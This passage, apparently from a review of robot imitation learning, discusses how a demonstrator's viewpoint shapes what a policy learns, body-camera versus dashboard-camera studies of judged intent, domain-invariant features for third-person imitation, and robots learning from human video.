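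In most of the experiments, the operator watched the whole arena. For comparison, the researchers collected another set of recordings in which the operator saw only the live video from the robot's camera. Each set contained 20,000 pairs of images and commands, about an hour of driving.

Every policy tested delivered substantially more boxes per unit of time when it had learned from the restricted operator. Each score averages only three runs, so small differences between policies mean little, but the improvement was consistent. The same person made all the demonstrations, so differences between operators can't explain the improvement, though practice could.

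Here, giving the operator the same view as the robot helped, even without an instruction to search. An operator who can see the whole arena can turn the robot towards a box behind it, and the recording will show a turn with no visible cause. With only the robot's view, the operator has to turn the robot to find the boxes, because nobody is likely to remember where 28 boxes are while other robots push them around. The operator still knew that the hole was in the middle, but it was there in every run, so the robots could learn its position too.

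Matsumoto and colleagues note that someone driving by the onboard camera may make choices that look poor from above, such as driving past a nearby box that is out of view. The comparison already accounts for such choices, because both sets contained the same amount of driving. The operator who saw less produced better training data per hour of recording.

The researchers also tripled the data from the operator with the full view. This helped robots that had learned among stationary robots, mainly when 20 robots shared the arena. Robots that had learned among moving ones improved only a little. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that better ways of collecting data may be more promising here than larger datasets. Even with the restricted view, recordings made among moving robots still produced worse policies than recordings made among stationary ones.

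### Operators who see less than the robot

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, go further and hide from the demonstrator some of what the robot can see. They leave the recordings complete, so only the demonstrator's behaviour changes. They aim to help a robot cope with tasks that nobody demonstrated, such as fitting a peg of a new shape into a hole.

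A demonstrator who can see all of a maze walks straight to the exit. This route is specific to that maze, so a policy trained to copy the demonstrator may memorise it and learn little about other mazes. A demonstrator who sees only the nearby squares has to try passages and turn back from dead ends, a strategy that also works in unfamiliar mazes.

Zisselman and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much reward a clone loses on new tasks, compared with the best policy for each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most proportional to

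E_demonstrator + E_fit + √(I / m) + 1 / n

Here m is the number of demonstrated tasks and n is the number of demonstrations per task. I is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal picture of it, which measures how much the demonstrator knows about which task it is. E_fit is the clone's error on its training data, and E_demonstrator is how often the demonstrator's actions differ from the best ones.

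A blindfold lowers I. Cutting I to a quarter halves its term, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks. But a blindfold may also increase E_demonstrator, since a person who can't see the exit will take some wrong turns. Zisselman and colleagues argue that E_demonstrator can stay at zero when the reward depends only on eventually finishing the task, but the wrong turns count when speed matters. The proof also assumes a limited list of possible actions, which suits a maze game better than a robot arm.

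In the maze experiment, 20 volunteers played a video game with and without a mask that hid everything except their immediate surroundings. In a comparison using 100 mazes and 2,000 demonstrations of each kind, players took an average of 28.6 steps with the full view and 51.6 with the mask. Clones of both groups scored similarly on mazes from the training set. On new mazes, clones of the masked players scored 6.37, compared with 3.35 for clones of the players with the full view.

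The masked players also produced more data, because their runs were longer. Zisselman and colleagues checked whether this mattered by training another clone on 4,608 demonstrations from players with the full view. These demonstrations contained slightly more steps in total than the masked set, but the clone scored only 3.65 on new mazes.

In the peg experiment, a robot arm holding a peg had to insert it into a tightly fitting hole. The operator watched video from two cameras on the robot's wrist. For the blindfolded runs, software covered the hole in the operator's video, so the operator had to turn the peg and feel for the fit. The starting position changed each time so that operators couldn't rely on memory. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the whole image instead of covering the hole.

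These are the results for robots that learned from a square and a star, then also attempted a plus and an ellipse:

| What the operator saw | Operator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise level 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise level 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise level 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
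| Covered hole | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Covering the hole raised success on the new shapes from about one attempt in five to nearly every attempt. It also helped with the training shapes, perhaps because an operator who can't see the hole shows the robot how to recover from small errors. Moderate noise also helped, but with the heaviest noise, operators failed in 42% of their own attempts, and their robots did worse on both training shapes than robots that learned from the clear image.

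Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that hiding too much can make a demonstrator wander almost at random, while hiding too little doesn't make them explore. The right amount depends on the task, and they leave how to find it to future work. They also made the peg demonstrations themselves, and knowing what the experiment was meant to show could have affected how thoroughly they explored. This doesn't apply to the maze game, which volunteers played.

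The blindfold solves a different problem from the one in the block experiment. Operators who saw the hole clearly were using the same wrist cameras as the robot, so the recordings contained the reason for every movement. The robot did badly on new shapes because it had learned from only two holes, and the advantage of the blindfold shrank as the researchers added training shapes. With the hidden block, the robot could not have learned which arm to use, however many extra demonstrations it received.

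Blindfolding operators can also teach a robot to ignore useful information. The robot may keep feeling for the fit even when its camera shows exactly how to turn the peg. This is probably worthwhile if new shapes are common, but a waste of time on a production line that uses only one.

### What to draw on the operator's screen

An operator's screen can show the robot differently from how a camera would. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, asked 18 beginners to control a simulated robot hand and put a mug in a box. A third of them saw the hand's real shape, which covered part of the scene. Another third saw only 11 markers at the fingertips and joints, all of them coloured and brighter near the mug. The last third saw the same markers, but only those on the thumb and index finger were coloured and became brighter near the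 mug.

Each group made 600 attempts. The researchers trained two kinds of policy on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One policy observed a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a depth camera measures, along with the robot's joint positions. The other observed the positions of the 11 hand markers and two points on the mug. The last two columns show how often each policy placed the mug within 400 time steps.

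| What the operator saw | Successful demonstrations | Policy with point cloud | Policy with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 320 of 600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| All markers highlighted | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Real hand, experienced operators | 360 of 400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The highlighted thumb and index finger clearly helped the operators, who also reported the lowest workload of the three groups of beginners. But their demonstrations were the least useful of the three for a policy given a point cloud. They were the most useful for a policy given markers, by only one percentage point at this time limit but by 14 points with a limit of 200 steps.

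Yamaguchi and colleagues relate this to the imitation gap, since operators may rely on cues that the policy doesn't receive. But the group with all the markers highlighted gained nothing when the policy received them too, so giving the operator and the policy the same markers wasn't enough. The brightness cue doesn't explain the difference between the groups either, since both had it and neither policy received it.

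Each group had only six people, so the differences between groups could partly reflect who was in them, and the researchers didn't run statistical tests comparing the groups. The two policies also had different network designs. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a view can help operators without helping the robot than it is for any particular way of drawing the hand.

### What a narrower view costs

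Operators generally work better when they see more. In *ViewVR* (2025), a camera that followed the operator's head raised success rates by 15% compared with a fixed one. Operators of a humanoid robot in *SPOT* (2026) took longer without stereo vision, because they misjudged distances and needed several tries. They also took longer with a narrow field of view, because they lost sight of one of the objects and had to look for it. A robot whose camera has an equally narrow view might benefit from seeing that search, but probably not from seeing the misjudged distances.

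The blindfolds had a similar drawback. Masked players took about 1.8 times as many steps in the maze, and operators took between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many to insert a peg, depending on its shape. But the matched comparisons in the maze and the box-pushing arena suggest that the extra time was worthwhile, because the learner learned more from an hour with a slower, less informed demonstrator than from an hour with a faster one.

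Headsets are less comfortable than ordinary screens. In the Maniformer study, operators lasted 62 minutes on average before reporting discomfort with an ordinary screen, but only 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset. The headset average excludes two sessions of 3 and 8 minutes as outliers, and including them would lower it to about 16 minutes. A screen showing the robot's own camera images restricts the operator's view just as well, so a headset is worth the discomfort mainly when the operator needs to move the camera. Remote operators also get faster with practice. Six who used ordinary screens went from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks.

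The Maniformer team recommends remote operation for tasks with hidden objects or a choice between different actions. When the cameras show everything that affects the operator's choices, operating the robot from beside it does no harm and may be faster.

Searching also makes it harder to check the quality of demonstrations. Because robots copy pointless detours, the Maniformer paper recommends judging demonstrations by path length and duration as well as success. Leaning over to find a block increases both, so a filter based only on these measures would favour operators who reached straight for a block the robot couldn't see. The paper therefore recommends keeping movements that gather information, which means someone has to check what the robot's camera showed before and after each detour.

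## One act filmed by a body camera and a dashboard camera

Human viewers can also misjudge an act because of where the camera was. Many American police officers wear a chest camera, which films what is in front of them but shows little of their own bodies. A patrol car's dashboard camera may show the officer too. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) tested whether the camera view affected people's judgments of whether an act was intentional.

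In eight experiments, 2,119 people watched short, silent videos and rated statements such as "The officer intentionally broke the car window" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Both versions of each incident started and ended at the same points, so neither group saw more of what led up to it. The table shows the average ratings.

| What viewers watched | Body camera | Dashboard camera |
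|---|---|---|
| Two police shootings and an officer breaking a car window | 5.10 | 5.61 |
| One man bumping into another (staged) | 2.66 | 3.25 |
| One woman bumping into another (staged) | 2.79 | 3.58 |
| A shooting and the car window, no special instruction | 5.26 | 5.82 |
| The same, when asked to take the officer's perspective | 5.12 | 5.94 |
| The same, when told of a neutral outcome | 5.50 | 5.73 |
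| The same, when told that innocent people were hurt | 5.39 | 5.86 |
| Four deliberate acts (staged), wearer's body hidden | 4.97 | 6.40 |
| The same four acts, with new viewers | 5.42 | 6.61 |
| An officer knocking on a car window, plus the police report | 3.09 | 3.63 |

Body-camera viewers gave the lower rating in all eight experiments. Turner and colleagues estimated an overall correlation of r = 0.30 between camera and rating (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.38), where 0 would mean that the camera made no difference. The two experiments that completely hid the wearer's body raise this average, with gaps of about one standard deviation, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the other six.

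In the police incidents, only the officers know what they intended, so the gap doesn't show which camera misled people.

### Deliberate acts with the wearer out of view

For the sixth experiment, actors performed four plainly deliberate acts: tipping over a cup, dropping a magazine, kicking over a bin and pulling down a stuffed animal. Viewers who understood what they were watching should have given ratings close to 7. Each of the 308 participants watched all four acts, with a randomly chosen view of each.

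The average rating was 6.40 when the camera filmed the actor's whole body from outside, and 6.46 when the actor wore a camera that showed their arms or feet. When the actor's body was out of view, the average fell to 4.97. This is still above the midpoint of 4, so viewers leaned towards intent, but they agreed less strongly and their answers varied more.

Here, people underestimated intent when they couldn't see the actor's body. The first-person view alone doesn't explain this, because people who watched first-person footage that showed the actor's limbs did as well as those with the outside view. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the camera that showed the limbs sat on the actor's shoulder instead of the chest, and the researchers filmed the views separately, with actors who had rehearsed the same movements.

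Because every act was deliberate, the experiment also can't show whether seeing the actor's body makes people more accurate or just more likely to see intent. A viewer who answered 7 every time would have seemed perfectly accurate. If an actor had knocked the cup over by accident, seeing the arm might have helped viewers recognize the slip, or it might have wrongly raised their ratings of intent. Turner and colleagues accept that a dashboard camera may also bias viewers, by making the officer more prominent.

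Body cameras and dashboard cameras differ less in how long they show the officer in real footage than in these staged videos. In 393 police videos from YouTube, the officer was on screen for an average of 37% of the time in body-camera footage and 54% in dashboard footage. Across the 26 videos in the experiments, the fitted rating was 1.45 points higher for an actor who was always on screen than for one who never was. At that rate, the 17-percentage-point difference in real footage would change the rating by only about 0.25 points. Once Turner and colleagues controlled for screen time, the type of camera no longer had a significant effect, but with so few videos, a remaining difference of nearly half a point would still fit the data.

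### Visibility or sympathy

Turner and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that people pay attention to human figures and see more intention in whoever they are paying attention to, so a wearer who is mostly out of view seems to have acted less intentionally. The other is that body-camera footage puts viewers in the wearer's position, so they take the wearer's side and want to avoid blame for whatever went wrong.

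If the sympathy explanation were right, asking people to take the officer's perspective should make little difference to those watching body-camera footage, because they would already be doing so. It should lower the ratings of those watching dashboard footage and so shrink the gap. Turner and colleagues gave this instruction to some of the 348 people in their fourth experiment, and a separate check confirmed that it had worked. The gap was 0.82 points with the instruction and 0.56 without it. This difference is small enough to be chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

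The sympathy explanation also predicts a gap between cameras only when viewers know that something bad has happened, because otherwise there is no blame to avoid. In the fifth experiment, some viewers learned that the broken glass had injured a baby in the back seat and that the man the officer shot was an innocent father of two. Others learned only that the person was a suspect. The gap was 0.47 in the first group and 0.23 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

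Turner and colleagues count this against the sympathy explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the perspective-taking result. The gap was larger where the sympathy explanation predicts it should be, and with only about 65 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Attention or missing evidence

The visibility explanation had a failure of its own. In the seventh experiment, 425 people watched the four deliberate acts again, and some of the videos with a hidden body came with the wearer's photo and name. If people underestimate intent because they forget about the wearer, this reminder should have helped. The average was 5.48 with the photo and name and 5.42 without, compared with 6.58 when the arms or feet showed. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order for the photo and the visible limbs, but the reported averages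 contradict it.)

Turner and colleagues suggest that a moving arm shows how an act unfolds, including hints about the actor's state of mind, while a photo does not. If so, the sight of the actor's body provides evidence of intent as well as attracting attention. A viewer who sees a cup tip over, but not the hand that tipped it, has less evidence for telling a push from a careless knock. The unseen hand would then be like the tail light missing from the motorway recordings, and it would be reasonable for the viewer to give a cautious rating.

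Attention probably matters too, because people's judgements can change even when the evidence is much the same. *The body-worn camera perspective bias* (Boivin, Gendron and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments by the psychologist Daniel Lassiter and others, who filmed one police interrogation from several angles. Viewers thought the confession was more voluntary when the camera focused on the suspect. Later studies found the same bias for other crimes and among experienced judges. UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Body Cams Give Police an Unintended Break?* describes a related 2016 finding that viewers attributed more blame or bad intent to people they watched in slow motion.

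All the viewers in these experiments were people, and the two explanations have different implications for a machine. A program that learns from video may not share people's tendency to look at human figures, so the attention bias may not carry over. But a hand outside the frame is missing for any viewer, including a robot that has to learn from someone else's viewpoint. The experiments show that a change of camera can alter what people infer from the same act, but they don't measure how large the effect would be for a program or whether it would go in the same direction.

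The idea that viewpoint affects judgements of intent goes back to the 1970s, when psychologists varied where observers sat or where a camera pointed. A better-known claim from the same period, the actor–observer asymmetry, is that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character. For example, someone who trips blames the wet floor, while an onlooker thinks they are clumsy. One might expect body camera footage to make observers judge more like actors.

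Psychologists long treated this asymmetry as established, but Malle and Knobe cite a meta-analysis of 173 studies that found an average effect near zero (between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations). The asymmetry is therefore a poor explanation for the body-camera result. The meta-analysis doesn't refute the result itself, because all of Turner and colleagues' viewers were judging someone else.

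### More intent but fewer indictments

In their last experiment, Turner and colleagues tested whether the camera also affects legal decisions. They had 203 jury-eligible people in Chicago read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic. The startled driver accelerated and crashed. Two of the three groups then watched a video of the incident, and everyone rated the officer's intent and decided whether to indict on four charges.

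| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intent rating | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73.4% | 48.6% | 70.6% |
| Would indict for battery | 75.9% | 52.8% | 69.1% |
| Would indict for aggravated battery | 75.9% | 48.6% | 60.3% |
| Would indict for official misconduct | 78.5% | 65.3% | 79.4% |

As before, intent ratings were lower for the body camera video than for the dashboard camera video. But people who watched the body camera video rated intent higher than people who had only read the report, and they were still less likely to indict on the first three charges. The differences for official misconduct were not statistically significant. With about 70 people in each group, the 12-point gap between the two videos on aggravated battery could also be due to chance.

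Turner and colleagues hadn't expected this. They found that intent ratings only weakly predicted decisions to indict. They suggest that people who read the report may have imagined something different from what the videos showed. A juror can also think an officer knocked on a window deliberately without thinking it was a crime. Lower intent ratings therefore don't explain why the body-camera group was more lenient than the group that saw no video.

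The researchers also drew 1,000 simulated grand juries of 16 people from each group, and the juries from the body-camera group were less likely to send the case to trial. The simulation shows how individual differences could affect a jury's decision, but it adds no new evidence that the differences are real, because it draws repeatedly from the same 203 people.

### Other scenes and other cameras

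Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the officer does. In the first study in *Look there!* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2019), people who watched body-camera footage thought the officer's behaviour was more justified, and chose more lenient punishments, than people who watched surveillance footage of the same encounter. The second study compared body-camera footage with bystanders' videos of four encounters, and an effect in the officer's favour appeared in only one.

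Jones and colleagues conclude that the bias arises when an officer uses their own body to seize someone. They say this is because the civilian is easier to see than the officer, and because a camera attached to a uniform can't properly capture some of the movements that reveal the officer's intent. These reasons match the two explanations above.

Other studies found effects in the opposite direction. Boivin and colleagues staged a scene in which a man raises a baseball bat and an officer shoots him. The choice of camera made no difference to the judgments of 231 viewers at a university, most of them students, but police trainees judged the officer more harshly after watching the body-camera version. Body-camera viewers reported that the man was further from the officer than other viewers did, which may have made the shot seem less necessary, especially to people trained to judge such distances.

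In *Content and Container* (Boivin, Bernier and colleagues, 2022), 216 people watched three more staged scenes, and whether body-camera viewers judged the police more harshly varied by scene. When an officer used a baton, 48% of body-camera viewers wanted him to have more training, compared with 27% of surveillance viewers. When officers shot a man who ran at them with a knife, 47% of body-camera viewers thought the level of force was appropriate, compared with 33% of surveillance viewers. In the third scene, opinions of the officers did not differ significantly between body-camera and phone footage. Most of the study's many comparisons showed no clear difference, so some of the differences it did find may be due to chance.

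These studies measured approval, not judged intent. Viewers who see an officer aim and fire are unlikely to think it was an accident. The question is whether the officer should have fired, which depends partly on what the officer noticed at the time. In *The eyes have it*, Murray, Lewinski and colleagues (2024) compared body-camera data with the eye and head movements of 44 officers in a use-of-force exercise. They point out that these cameras have a limited field of view and don't show where an officer's attention is. A body camera can therefore miss both the officer's movements and the cue that prompted them.

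The staged acts support the advice of Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, that "The wider the frame, the fairer the look" only for things that people did on purpose. Still, a second camera can show a movement that the first one missed. When there is only one recording, it may help to ask viewers to consider what it leaves out. *Psychological perspectives on the presentation of video evidence* (Granot and Igliozzi, 2023) presents pilot data suggesting that this instruction could narrow the gap between people who watch body-camera and dashboard footage of the same scene.

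## Imitating a demonstrator seen from another viewpoint

When a robot watches a person from across a room, its camera may miss part of what the person does. The robot must then do the task from its own viewpoint. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) proposed an early method for this in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*.

Their learner gets images of the demonstrator from one camera and images of its own attempts from another. The images aren't paired across the two cameras, whereas RAIL's encoders needed pairs from the same moment. The recordings also contain no actions for the learner to clone.

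### Two classifiers and a reversed gradient

The starting point was a 2016 method by Ho and Ermon for learners that share the demonstrator's view. A network called a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. The learner gets a reward whenever the classifier labels its behaviour as the demonstrator's. As the learner improves, the classifier becomes less accurate, until it does no better than chance.

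When different cameras film the demonstrator and the learner, the classifier can identify the learner from the background or the camera angle alone. The learner then gets no reward, however well it does the task.

Stadie and colleagues therefore split the classifier in two. Its early layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and two separate classifiers use them:

- The behaviour classifier judges whether the images come from a successful demonstration. It compares the features of two images four time steps apart, because a single image often doesn't show whether things are going well.
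- The viewpoint classifier guesses which camera an image came from.

Each classifier trains to reduce its own error. The features train to reduce the error of the behaviour classifier but to increase that of the viewpoint classifier:

loss for the features = (behaviour error) − λ × (viewpoint error)

Both errors are the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the viewpoint. Networks learn by following a gradient, which gives the direction to change each number in the network to reduce the error. The method reverses the sign of the viewpoint classifier's gradient before it reaches the features, so the features change in ways that make the viewpoint harder to recognise. Training alternates between updating the classifiers and letting the learner practise, using the behaviour classifier's output as the learner's reward.

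The method also needs images of failed attempts from the demonstrator's camera. Without them, every success would come from one camera and every failure from the other, so removing information about the camera from the features would also remove information about success.

### A point, an arm and a pendulum

Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, using images of 50 by 50 pixels. In the first two, a point moves to a target and an arm with two joints reaches for a target. In both, the demonstrator's and learner's camera angles differed by about 40 degrees, and the target changed colour. In the reaching task, the learner's arm also had different proportions from the demonstrator's. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, only the pendulum's colour changed.

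The learner found reasonable policies for all three tasks, although training was unstable at first. Hiding the viewpoint was essential, while comparing two images helped only slightly. Learners that shared the demonstrator's view did somewhat better. A policy learned from one view failed badly when applied unchanged to the other.

The researchers also varied the angle between the cameras. In the point task, the final reward varied roughly linearly with the angle, but the results for the arm were erratic. When they moved the camera in the pendulum task, the method failed because the remaining features contained "too little information". They attribute this to the lack of a target in the image. More generally, a high λ caused a similar problem because the features lost information before the behaviour classifier could use it.

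### When the viewpoint hints at the goal

Information about the viewpoint can also help predict the goal. Suppose a learner uses this approach to infer where people want their mugs. Half of its clips come from a wall camera in an office, where people put 90% of mugs in the sink and the rest on a shelf. The other half come from a robot's own camera in a house, where people put only 10% in the sink. Every clip clearly shows where the mug ends up.

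Features that record the mug's destination make the goal obvious, but they also let the viewpoint classifier guess the camera correctly 90% of the time. If the features have to hide the camera completely, they must look the same on average in both places. Any prediction based on them will then be "sink" equally often in both, in some share q of clips. The error rates therefore satisfy

office error + house error ≥ |0.9 − q| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.8

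so the learner is wrong about at least 40% of clips, although the answer is visible in all of them. If the features drop the destination altogether, the learner knows only that half of all mugs go in the sink. It would conclude that people don't care where their mugs go, when people in each place have a strong preference.

Whether this happens depends on λ. Suppose the features can record either the destination or nothing. Recording the destination gives a goal error of 0 and a viewpoint error of about 0.33, for a loss of −0.33λ. Recording nothing makes both errors 0.69, for a loss of 0.69 − 0.69λ. Recording nothing therefore gives the lower loss once λ exceeds about 1.9. If people in the office always used the sink and people in the house never did, this threshold would fall to 1.

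Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this limit:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ × (d_goals − d_features)²

Here d_goals and d_features measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently the goals and the features are distributed in the two sets of images. The bound applies when d_goals is at least as large as d_features. For the mugs, it gives a total error of at least 0.27. This is weaker than the 0.8 from direct counting, but the bound also covers features that only partly hide the viewpoint.

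Zhao and colleagues saw signs of the same effect when they trained networks with reversed gradients to recognise digits from collections that had different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly in the first few rounds of training and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept rising.

Engineers could avoid the problem with the mugs by collecting equal numbers of sink and shelf clips from each camera. But an example from Zhao and colleagues shows that balanced data isn't always enough. Adapted to cameras, it has two cameras facing each other across a table, where people move mugs to either side equally often. What is on the left for one camera is on the right for the other. If the features record only which side of the image the mug is on, they have the same distribution for both cameras, and the viewpoint classifier can do no better than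 chance. Yet any rule that infers the real direction from these features is wrong for one camera whenever it is right for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

### Choosing where to watch from

Hiding the viewpoint also can't restore anything that the camera missed. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Weinberger et al., 2023), the learner chooses a camera position for each demonstration. The paper's example is a kitchen robot learning to chop vegetables. From the side it can see how the knife moves, and from the front it can see where the fingers go.

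In their method, the learner watches its own attempts from the same viewpoint as the demonstration, so the classifier can compare the two without features that hide the viewpoint. In one test on the point task, using a separate classifier for each viewpoint worked best, and a single classifier that wasn't given the viewpoint was among the worst.

Klein and colleagues also work out when several partial views are enough. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour, and each view shows some linear combination of them. The learner's loss of reward is then less than

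ε/σ + ρ × D

where ε limits how badly the learner matches the demonstrator across the views. The views may show some features only faintly, and σ is smaller the fainter they are. ρ measures how much the reward depends on things that no view shows, and D is how much the behaviour of possible policies can differ. If the views together show everything, ρ is 0, and a learner that matches the demonstrator exactly in every view earns the same reward.

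This guarantee fails when the reward depends on a combination of things that appear in different views. Suppose a chef brings the knife down at irregular moments and draws their fingers back each time. A robot that makes both movements just as often but doesn't coordinate them would look right from the side and from the front, yet still cut its fingers. The learner would need one view that shows both the knife and the fingers.

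Choosing views carefully helped most when many of them were redundant or useless. In simulated grid worlds with several near-identical views, the learner did better choosing views actively than at random for the first two-thirds of the demonstrations. After that, random choice matched two of the three active strategies. When only one of six views showed the robot arm, learners that chose at random failed to learn. However, no strategy was best on every task, and useless views lowered performance even with the better strategies.

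A robot with a movable camera also has to choose its view while it works. *EgoAVFlow* (2026) trains a robot on first-person human video but lets it choose its own camera movements, because a person's view often doesn't suit the robot. Xiong and colleagues' robot, by contrast, copied its operator's head movements.

### Different bodies and different physics

The demonstrator may also have a different body. Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, translate each state of the demonstrator into a state of the learner, then train the learner on the translated demonstrations. The translation comes from simpler practice tasks that both can do, again without matched pairs, and has to meet three main conditions:

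- Translated movements should look like the learner's real movements on the same practice task.
- Translating a state and then translating it back should return the original.
- A state near the end of the demonstrator's task should become one near the end of the learner's.

The last condition rules out translations that look plausible moment by moment but scramble the order of the task.

| Difference between demonstrator and learner | Score |
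|---|---|
| View rotated by 180 degrees | 0.95 |
| Twice as much friction for the demonstrator | 0.99 |
| Three-joint arm to two-joint arm | 0.96 |
| Six-legged walker to four-legged walker | 0.78 |
| Four-legged walker to a simulated "cheetah" | 1.00 |

A score of 1 means that the learner did as well as an expert with the same body. The rotated view resembles the two cameras facing each other across the table. A method that only matched movements and translated them back and forth scored 0.17 on the rotated view, so the practice tasks were not enough without the other constraints. Raychaudhuri and colleagues' method fell to 0.64 without the condition on timing.

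These learners received exact joint positions rather than images. Rotating the coordinates doesn't hide any information, so the test shows that the method can match two complete views, but not that it works when one view is partly blocked, for example by a cup in front of the hand.

### What a moved camera costs

More recently, *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested real robots for robustness to camera position on four tasks. Ordinary behaviour cloning from a fixed camera succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the best existing alternative 30.6%. The paper's method, which also had to predict during training where the gripper and the important objects were relative to the camera, succeeded 68.1% of the time. The robot's body stayed the same throughout, so body differences can't account for the failures.

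This is almost the opposite of hiding the viewpoint, because the network learns to infer the geometry of each view. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) takes a similar approach and argues that a policy needs information about where the things in its image are relative to the robot.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) is closer to the older idea and trains the robot to act consistently across views. With a camera position it hadn't trained on, the robot put headphones on a stand in 14 of 30 attempts, up from 5. It succeeded every time at opening or closing a laptop lid, which is a larger target. The remaining failures with the headphones came partly from views that made depth hard to judge, a problem that consistency can't fix.

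### Robots that learn from human video

When a robot learns from video of a person, the two differ in body as well as viewpoint. Many researchers now reduce the difference in viewpoint by mounting the camera on the person's head, which gives a view closer to the robot's.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested whether a large model needs a special method to align human and robot data. They treated people as one more type of robot and added 14 hours of first-person video to the training of π0.5. For each task, the videos showed something missing from the robot recordings.

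| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

Human video didn't help when the model had little or no earlier training on robots, and it may have hurt performance on the dresser task. It helped substantially only after the model had trained on a wide range of robot tasks and places, and it helped more when that training included other types of robot.

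Kareer and colleagues also examined the model's internal features. Without earlier robot training, the features for people and robots formed separate groups, but these increasingly overlapped as the training became more varied. Stadie and colleagues had used a second classifier to force such an overlap, but here it appeared without one.

The difference in body still hurt performance. In a separate comparison on the table-clearing task, training with human data scored 25%, compared with 65% for data from the robot itself. On the egg and dresser tasks, human data was nearly as good as the robot's own. Data from a different robot also helped with clearing the table, but less than data from the robot itself, so the gap isn't unique to human data.

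### Does more data make alignment unnecessary?

At a larger scale, the variety of human video can outweigh the difference between human and robot bodies. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared models pretrained on 5,000 hours of either human or robot recordings and then trained further for simulated robot tasks. In unfamiliar scenes, the models pretrained on human video succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for those pretrained on robot recordings. Human video already gave better results at 500 hours.

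But researchers still do some of the alignment manually. Kareer and colleagues converted people's palm and finger positions into the format they used for robot grippers, and used only robot data to learn when to open and close the gripper. They also gave people wrist cameras like the robot's, which helped on two of the four tasks. *HumanScale* (2026), an earlier comparison of human and robot data at the same scale, also converted hand poses into robot movements.

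Matching the cameras still helps. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) altered human video to look as if it was shot from the robot's camera height, and performance improved on every task. Recording in varied places helped separately. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the score in a new place was 57.5% with robot data alone and 82.5% with human video from three places.

More human data can worsen a robot's performance if people and robots do the task differently. In *EgoWAM* (2026), people tended to hold a cup from the side, while the robot's gripper took it from the front. Behaviour cloning did worse with this human data added than with robot data alone. Adding human data helped when the human movements matched the robot's.

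*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for explicit alignment. Its software erases the person's arm from each image, draws in a gripper, and records the positions of the hands relative to each object. The distance from a hand to a mug is the same from every camera, so these relative positions remove information about the viewpoint but keep information about the goal, even if the two are correlated. With 30 minutes of human video per task and no robot data, the robot succeeded in 92.5% of trials. Five other methods that used the same videos succeeded in between 1.9% and 45%.

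A robot that learned from 30 minutes of remote operation scored 51.2%, but this comparison is less clear because the two robots used different learning methods. The human set also contained more demonstrations, since people finished each one in about 40 seconds and operators took about 60.

More video from one viewpoint does not always make up for a missing view. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer movements from third-person video. A single camera shows movement across the image well, but movement towards or away from the camera poorly. In simulation, the model accounted for 62% of the variation in this depth movement with one camera and 83% with two. Starting from a model already trained on 970,000 single-camera robot recordings, about a hundred times more data, did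 not produce the same improvement as adding the second camera.

The difference was smaller in simulation, where success was 56.2% with two cameras and 52.7% with the large single-camera set. The two did equally well on a benchmark with visual disturbances. On a real robot that learned partly from videos of human hands, success was 46% with two cameras and 21% with one. The robot needed the second camera only while learning to infer movements, not while doing the task. In simulation, adding a second view helped more than adding videos of up to four other robots, so engineers with a limited budget may do better to buy another camera than to film more kinds of demonstrator.

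## Learning from recordings that leave out the actions

A video of someone at work shows what happened but not the commands that caused it, so behaviour cloning has no actions to predict. Kareer and colleagues used measured hand positions in place of the missing actions, but most videos come without these measurements. In imitation from observation, the learner must infer the actions from the changes it sees, or learn without them.

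### Guessing the action between two states

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, proposed a method that starts from the learner's knowledge of its own body:

1. The learner acts at random and records each action with the states before and after it.
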